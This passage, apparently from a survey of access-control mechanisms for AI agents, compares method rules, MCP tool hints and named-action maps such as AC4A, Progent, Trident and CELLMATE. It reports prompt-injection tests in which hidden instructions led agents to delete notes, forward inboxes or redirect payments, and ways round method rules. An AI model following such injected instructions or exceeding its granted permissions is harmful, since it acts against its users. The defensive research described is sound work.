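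The zeros in the third column follow from the design and would hold for any model. Uppala put a proxy between the agent and the tools. It removes forbidden tools from the model's tool list and also checks each call, in case the model names one anyway. Its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds. The protocol's current specification allows this approach, since a server may return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. But hiding tools prevents an effect only if no remaining tool can produce it. An agent that can't see the refund tool but can run any program may still be able to issue a refund.

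Forcing the model to choose a tool also makes the test harsher than ordinary use, where it can choose none. Uppala ran a second test without that constraint, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list of permitted tools in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Llama had kept to the list best in the main test, so choosing a permitted tool and calling none when none fits seem to be separate skills. The figures don't show how many of Llama's calls went to forbidden tools. Haiku completed only 19.3% of 140 permitted requests exactly as expected, so its 99% may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools.

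Other evidence suggests that models can become much better at following written rules. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes a test based on Anthropic's 30,000-word document about how its Claude models should behave. Researchers divided the document into 205 rules and found that newer models, which Anthropic had trained on it, broke them much less often than older ones. Training a rule into a model takes far more work than adding a line to a prompt, and the training won't include a user's ban on purchases for one afternoon. Still, the result is evidence against the view that stated rules have little effect.

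How much to rely on an agent's compliance depends on the damage a failure could do as well as its likelihood. Anthropic separates the two, noting that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Breaking a rule once in a hundred tries may be acceptable if the rule protects a draft, but would be alarming if it protects a bank account.

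### A label on the tool

The Model Context Protocol offers a way to apply effect rules without asking the model. In this protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that runs the model and passes on its calls. Since March 2025 the developer of a server has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | What a client could do when true |
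|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | True | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

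By default, a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy things and reach anyone. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 2026 specification lists many protocol changes, but none to these hints. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing six proposals to change the hints.

The specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The answer was to let each client decide whether to trust the hints, based on what it knows about the server. A company can rely on labels that its own staff wrote, but can treat labels on a stranger's server only as information. In practice, most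 clients trust a server if the user chose to install it.

Even accurate labels have limits, because each hint describes a tool and not a particular call. The specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which runs any database query the model writes, whether it counts customer records or deletes them. The developer has to label the tool for its worst use, so a client that follows the label will also warn about harmless queries. Labels also can't show the risk of combining tools. A tool that searches a user's email is much riskier in a session with another tool that can send the results to strangers.

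Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers had none. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on servers they could reach, and 74.0% had at least one hint. But a single publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four hints on every one. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints. Missing hints matter most on dangerous tools. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 88%.

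Codex is one of the few clients in which a destructive hint affects the outcome. Yao and colleagues found in its source code that it prompts the user before a call unless the tool is labeled non-destructive and either read-only or limited to a closed set of systems. An accurately labeled email tool still triggers a prompt because it reaches the outside world, even though it only adds text.

Some labels mark a tool as both read-only and destructive. OpenAI documents that Codex always requires approval for a tool with a destructive hint, whatever the other hints are. Until a code change on 20 February 2026 (colby-oai, 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*), Codex asked only if the label expressly set the read-only hint to false. A read-only hint therefore overrode a destructive one, and Codex also didn't ask when the read-only hint was missing. Giving priority to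 the more cautious hint protects users from careless labelling, but Codex still won't ask about a destructive tool whose label falsely marks it as read-only and non-destructive.

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source clients and toolkits for building agents, and in 39 of them a destructive hint changed nothing. Some of the 39 asked for approval with or without the hint, and the rest ignored it. The exceptions were Codex and Qwen Code, which has a model classify calls. VS Code, a code editor, does use the read-only hint to skip approval questions. The team also connected four toolkits to a test server whose tool for deleting notes had a destructive hint but no other protection. The text that the agent read contained hidden instructions to delete an extra note. One of the five models tested never tried to follow these instructions. The other four made a total of 180 attempts, all of which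 succeeded.

Many more destructive tools could require human approval if clients acted on the hints. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. If every application asked the user to approve any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve tools whose labels make them look safer than the researchers judged them to be. Users would also be interrupted much more often. For tools that the researchers' software flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

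### Why state the effect at all

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. If safety depends on a label being true, they advise putting the limit elsewhere, such as in a credential's permissions. This advice is sound, but it might seem to leave little use for rules that forbid actions by their effects.

Rules that forbid changing outside state are still needed because no other kind of rule states what the user cares about. A user who says "don't buy anything" wants no purchases, whatever requests or tools the agent might use to make them. Restricting requests and hiding tools are ways to secure that result, and nobody can judge whether they work without first stating the result. When Google Web Accelerator deleted people's Backpack pages, it used only GET requests, so a rule that allowed safe HTTP methods would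 have permitted every deletion. A rule about effects is needed to identify those deletions as a failure.

An instruction such as "don't buy anything" also lasts longer than the mechanisms that enforce it. If a shop moves its checkout to a new address, a rule that blocks the old address no longer prevents a purchase, but the meaning of the instruction hasn't changed. To enforce it again, someone has to work out which requests now place an order.

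## Writing rules on the named action behind a request

Someone who knows how an application works can list the action each of its requests performs. Other people can then write rules about those actions without studying the requests. On Amazon, for example, a POST to a checkout address containing "place-order" submits the customer's order. If that request is listed as "PlaceOrder", a user can forbid PlaceOrder without seeing the address. If Amazon changes the address, someone has to correct one line of the list, and every rule about PlaceOrder works again.

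A program can check a rule on a named action as easily as a request rule, because looking up a request in a list takes no judgment. The rule also stays close to what the user wants, as an effect rule does. The difficult part is the list, or map, which someone has to write and keep current. If the map lists the wrong action for a request, the program will make the same mistake every time.

### Permissions on a calendar

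Sharma and Grossman (2026) develop this approach in *AC4A* for agents that call programming interfaces. They object that agents today get access to all of an interface or none of it. A user who wants one event added to a calendar has to let the agent read, change or delete anything in that calendar.

An application that supports AC4A describes its data as a tree. A calendar's tree has years at the top, then months, then days, and permission for one branch covers everything below it. Each permission pairs a branch with an action. `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with `read` lets an agent see the events of June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January. The application's developer chooses the actions. In the calendar, `read` allows viewing events, `create` allows adding them, and `write` allows changing or deleting them. An agent with only `create`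 can add a meeting but can't delete another to make room for it.

The developer also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The difference function compares a needed permission with a granted one and returns the part that the grant doesn't cover. When an agent makes a call, AC4A subtracts the user's grants for that action from the needed permissions, one grant at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

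Suppose an agent asks for all events from 20 June to 10 July 2026. The permission function counts in whole months, and the user has granted read access to June:

```
Needed (read):      June 2026, July 2026
Granted (read):     June 2026
Remaining:          July 2026  ->  refuse the call
```

AC4A refuses the whole call, and its dashboard displays the remainder so that the user can see which permission is missing.

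Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the check with a calendar agent that began with no permissions:

| What the agent tried | Permission needed | Permission held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find free time in June 2026 | June, `read` | None | Refused |
| Find free time in June again | June, `read` | June, `read` | Allowed |
| Find free time in July | July, `read` | June, `read` | Refused |
| Add an event on 29 June | 29 June, `create` | June, `read` | Refused |

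The July request failed because it was for data in a different branch of the tree, and the new event failed because it needed permission for a different action. The agent then tried to book flight DL 1847. It could already read all flight data, but booking required `create` permission for that flight, and paying required separate permission to read the user's credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so the demonstration shows that the check works but doesn't measure how often agents overreach.

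The difference function can safely err toward refusing access. For example, credit card transactions may appear in the tree both by month and by how recent they are. If an agent may read the last five transactions and asks for January's, a cautious function treats the two as unrelated, even if all of January's transactions are among the last five. AC4A then refuses a call it could have allowed, which is inconvenient but exposes no data.

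Errors in the permission function are more dangerous, because AC4A has no independent way to find out what a call does. If the function reports that a call reads January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January. Such errors are easy to make. The paper's own sample function for a calendar chooses the action by looking for words in the call's name. "Reserve", "create" or "add" means `create`, "update", "edit" or "modify" means `write`, and any other name counts as `read`. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission, and the log would show a permitted read.

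AC4A applies the same permissions to browser agents by hiding parts of the page. A configuration file links page elements to resources and actions. For example, it links Outlook's "New event" button to `create`. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers every listed element that the agent has no permission for. Elements missing from the file stay visible, since most of a page is headings and menus that need no protection. As a result, an agent could use a new Delete button without permission until someone added the button to the file.

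Sharma and Grossman call maintaining these maps the most significant practical limitation of their system. They wrote a working file for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but a change to the page could break it. AC4A also doesn't support conditions on values, so to allow only purchases under $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given `write` access to change one event could later delete another on the same date.

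### Rules on a tool's name and arguments

When an agent has well-labelled tools, the tool's name and arguments can serve as the named action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as allowing `send_slack_msg` only if `to` is `alice`. It applies forbid rules first, then allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, and the model proposes adding the tools for that. Progent then compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that settles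 logical questions exactly. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old one already permitted every call it permits. Any expansion needs approval. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the model to propose adding `send_email`, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

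*Trident* (2026) adds a memory of earlier calls to such rules, which a check on single calls lacks. A Trident policy is a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted steps between them, so it can limit the order and number of calls and compare a call with values saved from earlier ones. An ordinary call must pass three layers of policy: an administrator's root policy for all tasks, a ceiling for the current task, and a task policy for what the agent may do at that moment. In the running example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's forwarded email, which includes an invoice. The permissions must exist before the agent reads the email, but only the email names the caterer. Trident therefore uses a template that permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from the company's vendor records. Once the agent looks up the caterer there, Trident fills in the account, and the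 payment uses up the template. If an attacker adds "new" bank details to the email, a payment to that account fails because it isn't in the vendor records. An inflated invoice could still pass if it stayed within the cap, because the amount comes from the email, but the money would go to the real caterer.

Both systems depend on tools having meaningful names and arguments. They also tie each restriction to a particular tool, so if two tools can send mail, a limit on recipients has to appear in the rules for both. An AC4A permission instead covers a resource however the agent reaches it.

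### A map of requests for browser agents

A browser agent's click has no useful name or arguments that a rule could refer to. Meng and colleagues also note that an attacker who controls part of a page may be able to change what a button does between the permission check and the click. Their sandbox, CELLMATE, therefore identifies the action from the request the browser sends to the site instead of the click.

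To do so, it needs what the researchers call an agent sitemap. Ordinary sitemaps list a site's pages for search engines, while an agent sitemap lists the requests that matter for security and names the action behind each one. The site's developers would publish it at a known address on their own domain. They, or a trusted third party such as a company's administrator, would also supply ready-made policies on the named actions. Part of the researchers' map for Amazon looks like this:

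| Request to www.amazon.com | Named action | Available policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST `/cart*` | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most a chosen amount |

At the start of a task, CELLMATE selects policies that fit the user's request and displays them for confirmation. The user can change them then or later, but otherwise they stay fixed. CELLMATE denies requests by default, so an agent working on Amazon can't open the user's Gmail, even if a product review contains instructions to do so. A separate list lets Amazon's pages load images and other material from outside servers.

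Suppose the user asks the agent to check out only if the total is at most $50. CELLMATE selects the conditional policy for PlaceOrder and sets its limit to $50. The total appears on the checkout page, not in the request, so the sitemap also records where on the page to find it. CELLMATE runs as a Chrome extension, which monitors that location and saves the latest value because the browser will have discarded the page by the time the order request is sent. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension identifies the request as PlaceOrder and allows it only if the saved total is within the limit.

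This check can go wrong if the agent increases a quantity and orders before the page updates the total. Amazon prevents that by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues built a relay as a stopgap to slow the agent's rapid changes.

A second weakness is in the rule itself. An agent could place two $49 orders, and each would satisfy the rule even though the user had spent $98. CELLMATE can therefore count matching requests, which turns the rule into "at most $50, and only once". The counter doesn't track the sum, so a user who wanted to allow several small orders within a $50 budget would need a rule that kept a running total.

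### Choosing permissions from the user's task

Even with a correct map, the system must still decide which actions a task needs, and CELLMATE uses a language model for this. The model first predicts which sites the task involves, then picks the smallest sufficient set of ready-made policies for each site, including values such as the $50 limit. It receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so hostile text on a web page can't influence the choice.

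To test this, Meng and colleagues adapted 209 tasks from WebBench, an existing collection of browser tasks. They rewrote vague tasks to include realistic limits, such as a maximum price, and to name the site in a natural way. Two researchers independently labelled the minimum policies for each task and then settled their disagreements. A model's answer counted as correct only if it matched that set exactly. The last column covers the 32 retail tasks in which the model also had to fill in values:

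| Model | Retail (149 tasks) | Travel (36) | Version control (24) | Retail, policies and values both correct (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

All three models exceeded 94% in every category, but filling in values was harder. When asked to add a hair dryer to a cart and then change the quantity to three, the models often left out the quantity for the first step. There were only 32 tasks, so the gap between 81% and 97% is five answers.

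The errors differ in how much harm they can do. When a user wanted to create and rename a list, one model omitted the permission to rename it, which would only stop the task halfway. Another mistake was to grant more permission than the task required, which leaves room for an attack. Models also confused similar objects. For a request to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, a model chose the policy for adding items to a shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit. The confirmation step may catch such mistakes, but only if the user notices that the policy is for the cart instead of the wishlist.

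The rewritten tasks are also clearer than many real requests. CELLMATE refuses a task such as "purchase a coffee maker" because it names no shop, and a task such as "follow the commands on website.com" is too vague for anyone to choose a narrow policy. In a separate test, 136 tasks named no site, so the right answer was to select none. The three models got between one and five of these wrong, typically by guessing from a brand name. For example, they chose sony.com for a request to post a question on a Sony television's product page.

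Progent's model has a harder task because it writes rules from scratch instead of picking them from a list. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o. The rate fell to 2.5% with only the initial policy, to 1.0% when the model could update the policy and the system approved every expansion automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so few updates needed review.

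On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools. A policy that relies on names can't separate the two, so whoever writes it has to know beforehand which tools to trust. When the researchers wrote rules with that knowledge, the rate fell to zero.

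Progent is weaker on tasks where the agent must read a stranger's text to learn what to do next. Its model has that text in its input when it proposes new rules, so an injection can lead it to propose harmful ones. The solver will flag these rules as expansions, but the defence then depends on the approver rejecting them. Trident's policy-writing model never receives the stranger's text. It works only from the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, or from the user's own words if the user asks for a change.

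*Trident* compares its system with Progent on ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to content that contains an injection. Across four models, when the user granted every approval request, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs against Progent and 3.4% to 4.8% against Trident. When the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, attacks succeeded in 5.8% to 11.9% of runs against Progent and none against Trident. Trident also completed more tasks under attack, 54% to 74% compared with 34% to 69% for Progent. The same team designed Trident and the benchmark, and it ran Progent with policies written for AgentDojo, so the test may favour Trident. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1, both systems completed 64.0% of tasks under attack, but attacks succeeded in 4.6% of runs against Progent and 0.1% against Trident.

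Trident's separation makes it more expensive than Progent. With GPT-4.1, a ReplanInject run cost 3.8 times as much. The separation also doesn't help when a request such as "do what Jane's email says" lets the email determine every action. In that case, no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's, so Trident has to ask the user.

Some people will prefer to skip these questions. AC4A has a mode named "YOLO", in which a model infers and grants whatever permission the agent needs. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond the log it leaves.

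### Twelve attacks on GitLab

Accurate policy selection is little evidence that the sandbox will contain an agent that has gone wrong. Meng and colleagues tested containment separately on GitLab with two harmless tasks, which were commenting on an issue and upvoting it. CELLMATE correctly selected only the permission to read and write issues.

The researchers then tested the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. They replaced the agent with 12 scripts, one for each GitLab attack in WASP, a public benchmark for browser agents. Among other things, the scripts tried to delete projects, send secret tokens to an outside site, register the attacker's login key and add the attacker as a collaborator. CELLMATE blocked all 12. The scripts are a stronger test than injected text, which current models often ignore. In the team's own runs of WASP, the original attacks succeeded less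 than 17% of the time against one model and less than 7% against the others.

Every scripted attack in CELLMATE's evaluation needed an action that the policy didn't permit, so the evaluation didn't test for harm done through permitted ones. An agent with permission to comment on issues can post a confidential file or a phishing link as a comment, and CELLMATE doesn't examine the content. The evaluation left out WASP's Reddit attacks because most of them consist of harmful comments that the agent is allowed to post. In a log of named actions, such a comment would look the same as the one the user asked for.

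The check adds a modest delay. Over 30 trials, a sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab took an average of 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds with a map of 100 entries (7.25% longer), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). GitLab documents about 190 programming interfaces for its users, so a fairly complete map would fall between those two sizes. Users would rarely notice the delay, since an agent usually spends far more time waiting for its model.

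Making the map takes more effort than running it. For GitLab, the researchers wrote 51 entries by hand, even though they could work from the site's open-source code, which lists the addresses it accepts and the function that handles each one. They compare the work to writing documentation for a programming interface, which many developers already do, and suggest that tools could automate it for sites built on common frameworks. The map needs an update whenever the site adds a security-relevant request or changes what an existing one does. A redesign can also break it. The Amazon map finds the order total by its position, fourth in a list on the page, so an extra line for a discount could make CELLMATE read the wrong number. A permanent label on the total would avoid this, but Amazon would have to add it.

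Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if a map is incomplete or incorrect, an agent has only the protection that browser agents have today. Default deny is therefore most dependable between sites, where it doesn't require anyone to have described every request correctly. CELLMATE doesn't cover WebSocket messages, because each site encodes them in its own way, or agents that can change browser settings or open local files. So far it handles only tasks that consist of a single request from the user.

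### Whether sites publish such maps

No site appears to publish the kind of agent sitemap CELLMATE needs. The researchers wrote the maps for Amazon and GitLab themselves. Several related proposals would have sites describe their actions to agents, but for other purposes.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file named `agent-permissions.json`, modeled on robots.txt, the file in which sites ask search crawlers to stay away from certain pages. A site could use the new file to forbid clicks on some buttons, limit an agent to ten posts an hour, or ask for human confirmation before an agent follows a link. These rules state the site's wishes rather than the user's permissions, and nothing forces an agent to obey them. Marro and colleagues expect many agents to comply voluntarily, as major search engines do with robots.txt, which would let sites concentrate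 on blocking the rest.

The closest thing in use is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer an agent named tools such as `checkout`. Sites can try it in a public trial that began with version 149 of Chrome (Google Chrome, 2026). In its security guidance, Google Chrome (2026) recommends that sites use one label for tools that only read and another for consequential actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. Google Chrome (2026) advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly states otherwise.

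Few sites have adopted any of this. *WebMCP*, a page from the website-auditing company Lumar, cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no use of WebMCP outside demonstrations, although Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify had announced plans. Other new ways of advertising an interface to agents are also rare. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that two of them, MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs, together appeared on fewer than 15 of the 200,000 popular domains it scanned. Adoption could rise quickly if site owners don't have to do the work. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* describes a preview feature from Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites. The feature adds WebMCP tools to a site's pages without new code from the owner, but it also means that the people who know the application best no longer choose the tools' names.

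Even a site's own developers can choose a confusing name. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* describes a shop with a tool named `finalizeCart`, which could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. A user who only wanted to see the final cart might end up buying its contents. CELLMATE's map would have the same problem if a developer gave PlaceOrder a vaguer name.

A rule on a WebMCP tool also controls less than a rule based on an agent sitemap, because WebMCP adds tools to a page but leaves the ordinary buttons in place. If a user forbids the `checkout` tool, an agent that can click may still place an order by pressing the Buy button, which doesn't call the tool. A sitemap would identify that order by its request, however the agent placed it.

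## Choosing between the kinds of rule: one task under each

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a software project's open issues on a code-hosting site and post one comment telling the person who reported a crash which release fixes it. The site and session are fictional, but every type of request listed below also occurs on real sites.

A safe-methods rule for this agent would allow GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests to any host and refuse the rest. A ban on changes would forbid it to change anything on an outside system, except the logs that servers keep of every visit. A named-action rule would allow two actions on this project, ReadIssues and PostComment, and refuse everything else.

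The verdicts below assume that whoever applies the ban recognises every change visible in a request, and that the map that the named actions rely on is accurate for the whole site. For tools, both checks can use only the label.

| Request | What the user wants | Safe methods only | Ban on changes | Named actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the list of issues (GET) | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
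| Search the issues (POST) | Allow | Refused, wrongly | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read an issue's comments through GraphQL (POST) | Allow | Refused, wrongly | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post the comment (POST) | Allow | Refused, wrongly | Refused, wrongly | Allowed |
| Post a second comment (POST) | Refuse | Refused | Refused | Allowed, wrongly |
| Delete the project (DELETE) | Refuse | Refused | Refused | Refused |
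| Follow a link that unsubscribes the user (GET) | Refuse | Allowed, wrongly | Refused | Refused |
| Load an image from another host (GET) | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, wrongly |
| Make a private project public (POST) | Refuse | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Call a tool labelled read-only that only reads (POST) | Allow | Refused, wrongly | Allowed | Allowed |
| Call a tool labelled read-only that also assigns the issue to the user (POST) | Refuse | Refused | Allowed, wrongly | Allowed, wrongly |
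| **Wrongly refused / wrongly allowed** | | **4 / 1** | **1 / 1** | **1 / 2** |

These counts illustrate how the rules work. They are not measured rates, and a different set of requests would change them. Some errors also matter more than others. A refused image only leaves a gap on the page, but the task is impossible without the comment, and only the named-action rule lets the agent finish it.

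Small repairs would leave the ban and the named-action rule with one error each, the mislabelled tool. An exception for one comment removes the ban's wrong refusal. A limit of one comment and a list of hosts that may supply images remove two of the named-action rule's three errors. The safe-methods rule is harder to repair, because the search, the GraphQL read, the comment and the tool each need an exception, and most of those exceptions would also let changes through.

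### Verdicts that depend on how the site works

The unsubscribe link passes the safe-methods rule because it sends a GET, even though the site makes a change in response. Some servers also accept, as a GET, a request that their own pages send as a POST. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, tested 10,000 popular sites by replaying recorded POST requests as GET requests and comparing the responses. At least one request got an equivalent response both ways on 407 sites, or 12.7% of the 3,200 where they had captured any POST requests. Many of these requests may be harmless searches, since a matching response doesn't prove that anything changed. The crawler also never logged in, so it couldn't test what a signed-in user can do. The study shows that blocking POST may leave the same operation available by GET, but not how often an agent could get round a method rule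 this way.

With GraphQL, only the request body shows whether a POST reads or changes data. A checker has to parse the text in the body's "query" field, a name that GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* calls a misnomer because the field can also hold a change. Some sites store the text in advance and let the client send a short identifier instead, in which case the checker also needs the site's list of identifiers. The named-action rule gets this row right only if its map covers both the parsed text and the stored identifiers.

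A second comment is most likely after a timeout, when the agent doesn't know whether the first one went through. Repeating the call may post the comment twice, and assuming success may leave it unposted. Trofimov and Novikov show that no general rule for the agent can resolve this unless the tool offers a way to check the outcome. A limit on the number of calls can prevent the duplicate, at the risk of leaving the comment unposted. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language that deducts each attempt from the limit before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the attempt fails. With a limit of one comment, a failed first attempt would leave the user with none, which is easier to fix than a duplicate that other people have already read.

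The mislabelled tool may come from an honest developer who changed the code and forgot to update the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and the model flagged 9.93% as inconsistent. In one example, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to the user's history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics report. Fewer than 9.93% of the tools make changes that their descriptions omit, because the most common problem was a description that claimed functions the code didn't have.

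### What each check has to know

In their survey, Zhou and Zhang sort recent mechanisms into four groups: writing policies, handling identity and delegation, checking actions, and controlling the flow of information. For each mechanism, they list what it controls and what its guarantee depends on. Progent's guarantee, for example, depends on what the tools actually do and who may update the policy. AC4A's depends on a correct model of the application, and CELLMATE's depends on every relevant request passing through its check.

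The survey also gives a condition that any of these mechanisms must meet to preserve an approved policy:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is every event those controls would allow, α translates those events into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition is that the controls must not allow any effect the policy forbids. If P is "read the issues and post one comment", the safe-methods rule breaks the condition by letting the agent unsubscribe the user. Refusing the comment doesn't break the condition, because controls may block permitted work. For a limit such as "one comment", the sets contain whole histories instead of single effects.

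The three kinds of rule differ mainly in where the translation α comes from. The safe-methods rule takes it from the web standard, assuming that GET means reading. A named-action map is the translation written down in advance. For a ban on changes, a model usually works out the translation for each action, or a program takes it from a label.

| | Safe methods only | Ban on changes | Named actions |
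|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker must know | The request's method | What the action would change | Which action each request performs |
| Who supplies that knowledge | The web standard, if the site's developers followed it | A model, or the developer who labelled the tool | The site's developers, or whoever writes the map |
| Same verdict every time | Yes | With a label, yes; with a model, not necessarily | Yes, once someone has fixed the policy |
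| Usual error | Refusing reads and wanted changes sent by POST | Missing a change that the label or description doesn't reveal | Refusing requests missing from the map |
| Upkeep | Very little | Correcting labels, or retesting the model | Revising the map whenever relevant requests change |
| When the site changes | The rule carries on, whether or not GET still only reads | The wording still applies, but labels may be out of date | New requests fail; old ones with new effects may pass |

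A named-action rule usually errs by blocking actions it should allow, but only if the system refuses unknown requests. If unlisted requests pass by default, as unlisted page elements do in AC4A's browser version, a gap in the map lets actions through instead.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes the strictest way to enforce a rule about effects. Each tool call needs a contract listing every effect it could produce, including effects on third parties. The check allows a call only if it has a contract and the user's grant covers every effect listed. The paper proves that no effect outside the grant can then occur, provided that every contract is complete and every effect goes through a check. Any effect that occurs must be in the contract of the call that produced it, and the check has already confirmed that the grant covers everything in that contract.

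The hard part is obtaining complete contracts. If the contract for the mislabelled tool lists only "read issue", the check will pass the call and the tool will assign the issue anyway, with no sign that the guarantee failed. A cautious contract can block permitted actions. If the code-hosting site can certify only that its comment tool "may write to the project", the check will block a permitted comment, because the contract is broader than permission for one comment. Wei and Xiong's design is a formal model, and they have not measured it in operation.

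### Policies stated by consequence

Other researchers have tried to make effect rules practical by sorting tools by their consequences. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses four types: a tool can compute an answer from its arguments alone, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or make one that nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs to the last type, and so would posting the agent's comment if the code-hosting site emails comments to everyone who follows an issue.

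In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label tools with consequences such as deleting, sending and spending, based on each tool's name, description and argument list. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, including many ambiguous ones. The model gave exactly the same set of consequences as the people for 72.5% of the tools. Matching keywords did so for 43.3%, and sorting tools into broad read, write and admin scopes did so for only 16.7%. The model's lead was smaller when only a tool's main consequence had to match, at 90.0% against 78.3% for keywords and 75.8% for scopes.

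Yan then simulated a user who forbids one type of action. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful blocks to 7%. The remaining misses came from labels the model had assigned with confidence.

The model's action labels also varied between runs for five of ten difficult tools, each classified ten times, but stayed the same for ten clear tools. Yan's program saves the labels after the first run, which keeps later verdicts consistent but also preserves any mistake in the labels.

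Consistent enforcement doesn't guarantee a consistent policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes enforcement by an AI guardrail, whose verdicts can vary, from enforcement by code that a model writes for each task or derives once from a policy. Once written, the code gives repeatable verdicts, but a model that rewrites it for the same task may produce different code. Similarly, when a model picks the permitted actions for named-action rules, as in CELLMATE, it may pick different ones if asked again for the same task.

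Consequences are easy for users to understand, but Yan found people reluctant to commit to rules about them. In a user study with fixed, checked labels, 35 people without software backgrounds chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. A simulated assistant then attempted 18 actions for each participant, seven of them beyond its task. The rules and the participants' later answers together stopped 97 of the 245 actions beyond the task, or 40%.

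Two other groups set no rules beforehand. One approved or refused every action and stopped 60% of the unwanted ones. The other decided only on actions that a model referred to it, and stopped 54%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided on every action remained statistically reliable.

One reason may be that a single consequence often covers both wanted and unwanted actions. In the issue-tracker task, "never publish" would block the comment, while "allow" would permit any number of comments. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for reading private information, where "never" would have blocked only attempts that went beyond the task. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

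### When the site or the rules change

If the code-hosting site moves its comment form to a new address, the named-action rule blocks the comment until someone updates the map, though this failure is at least easy to notice.

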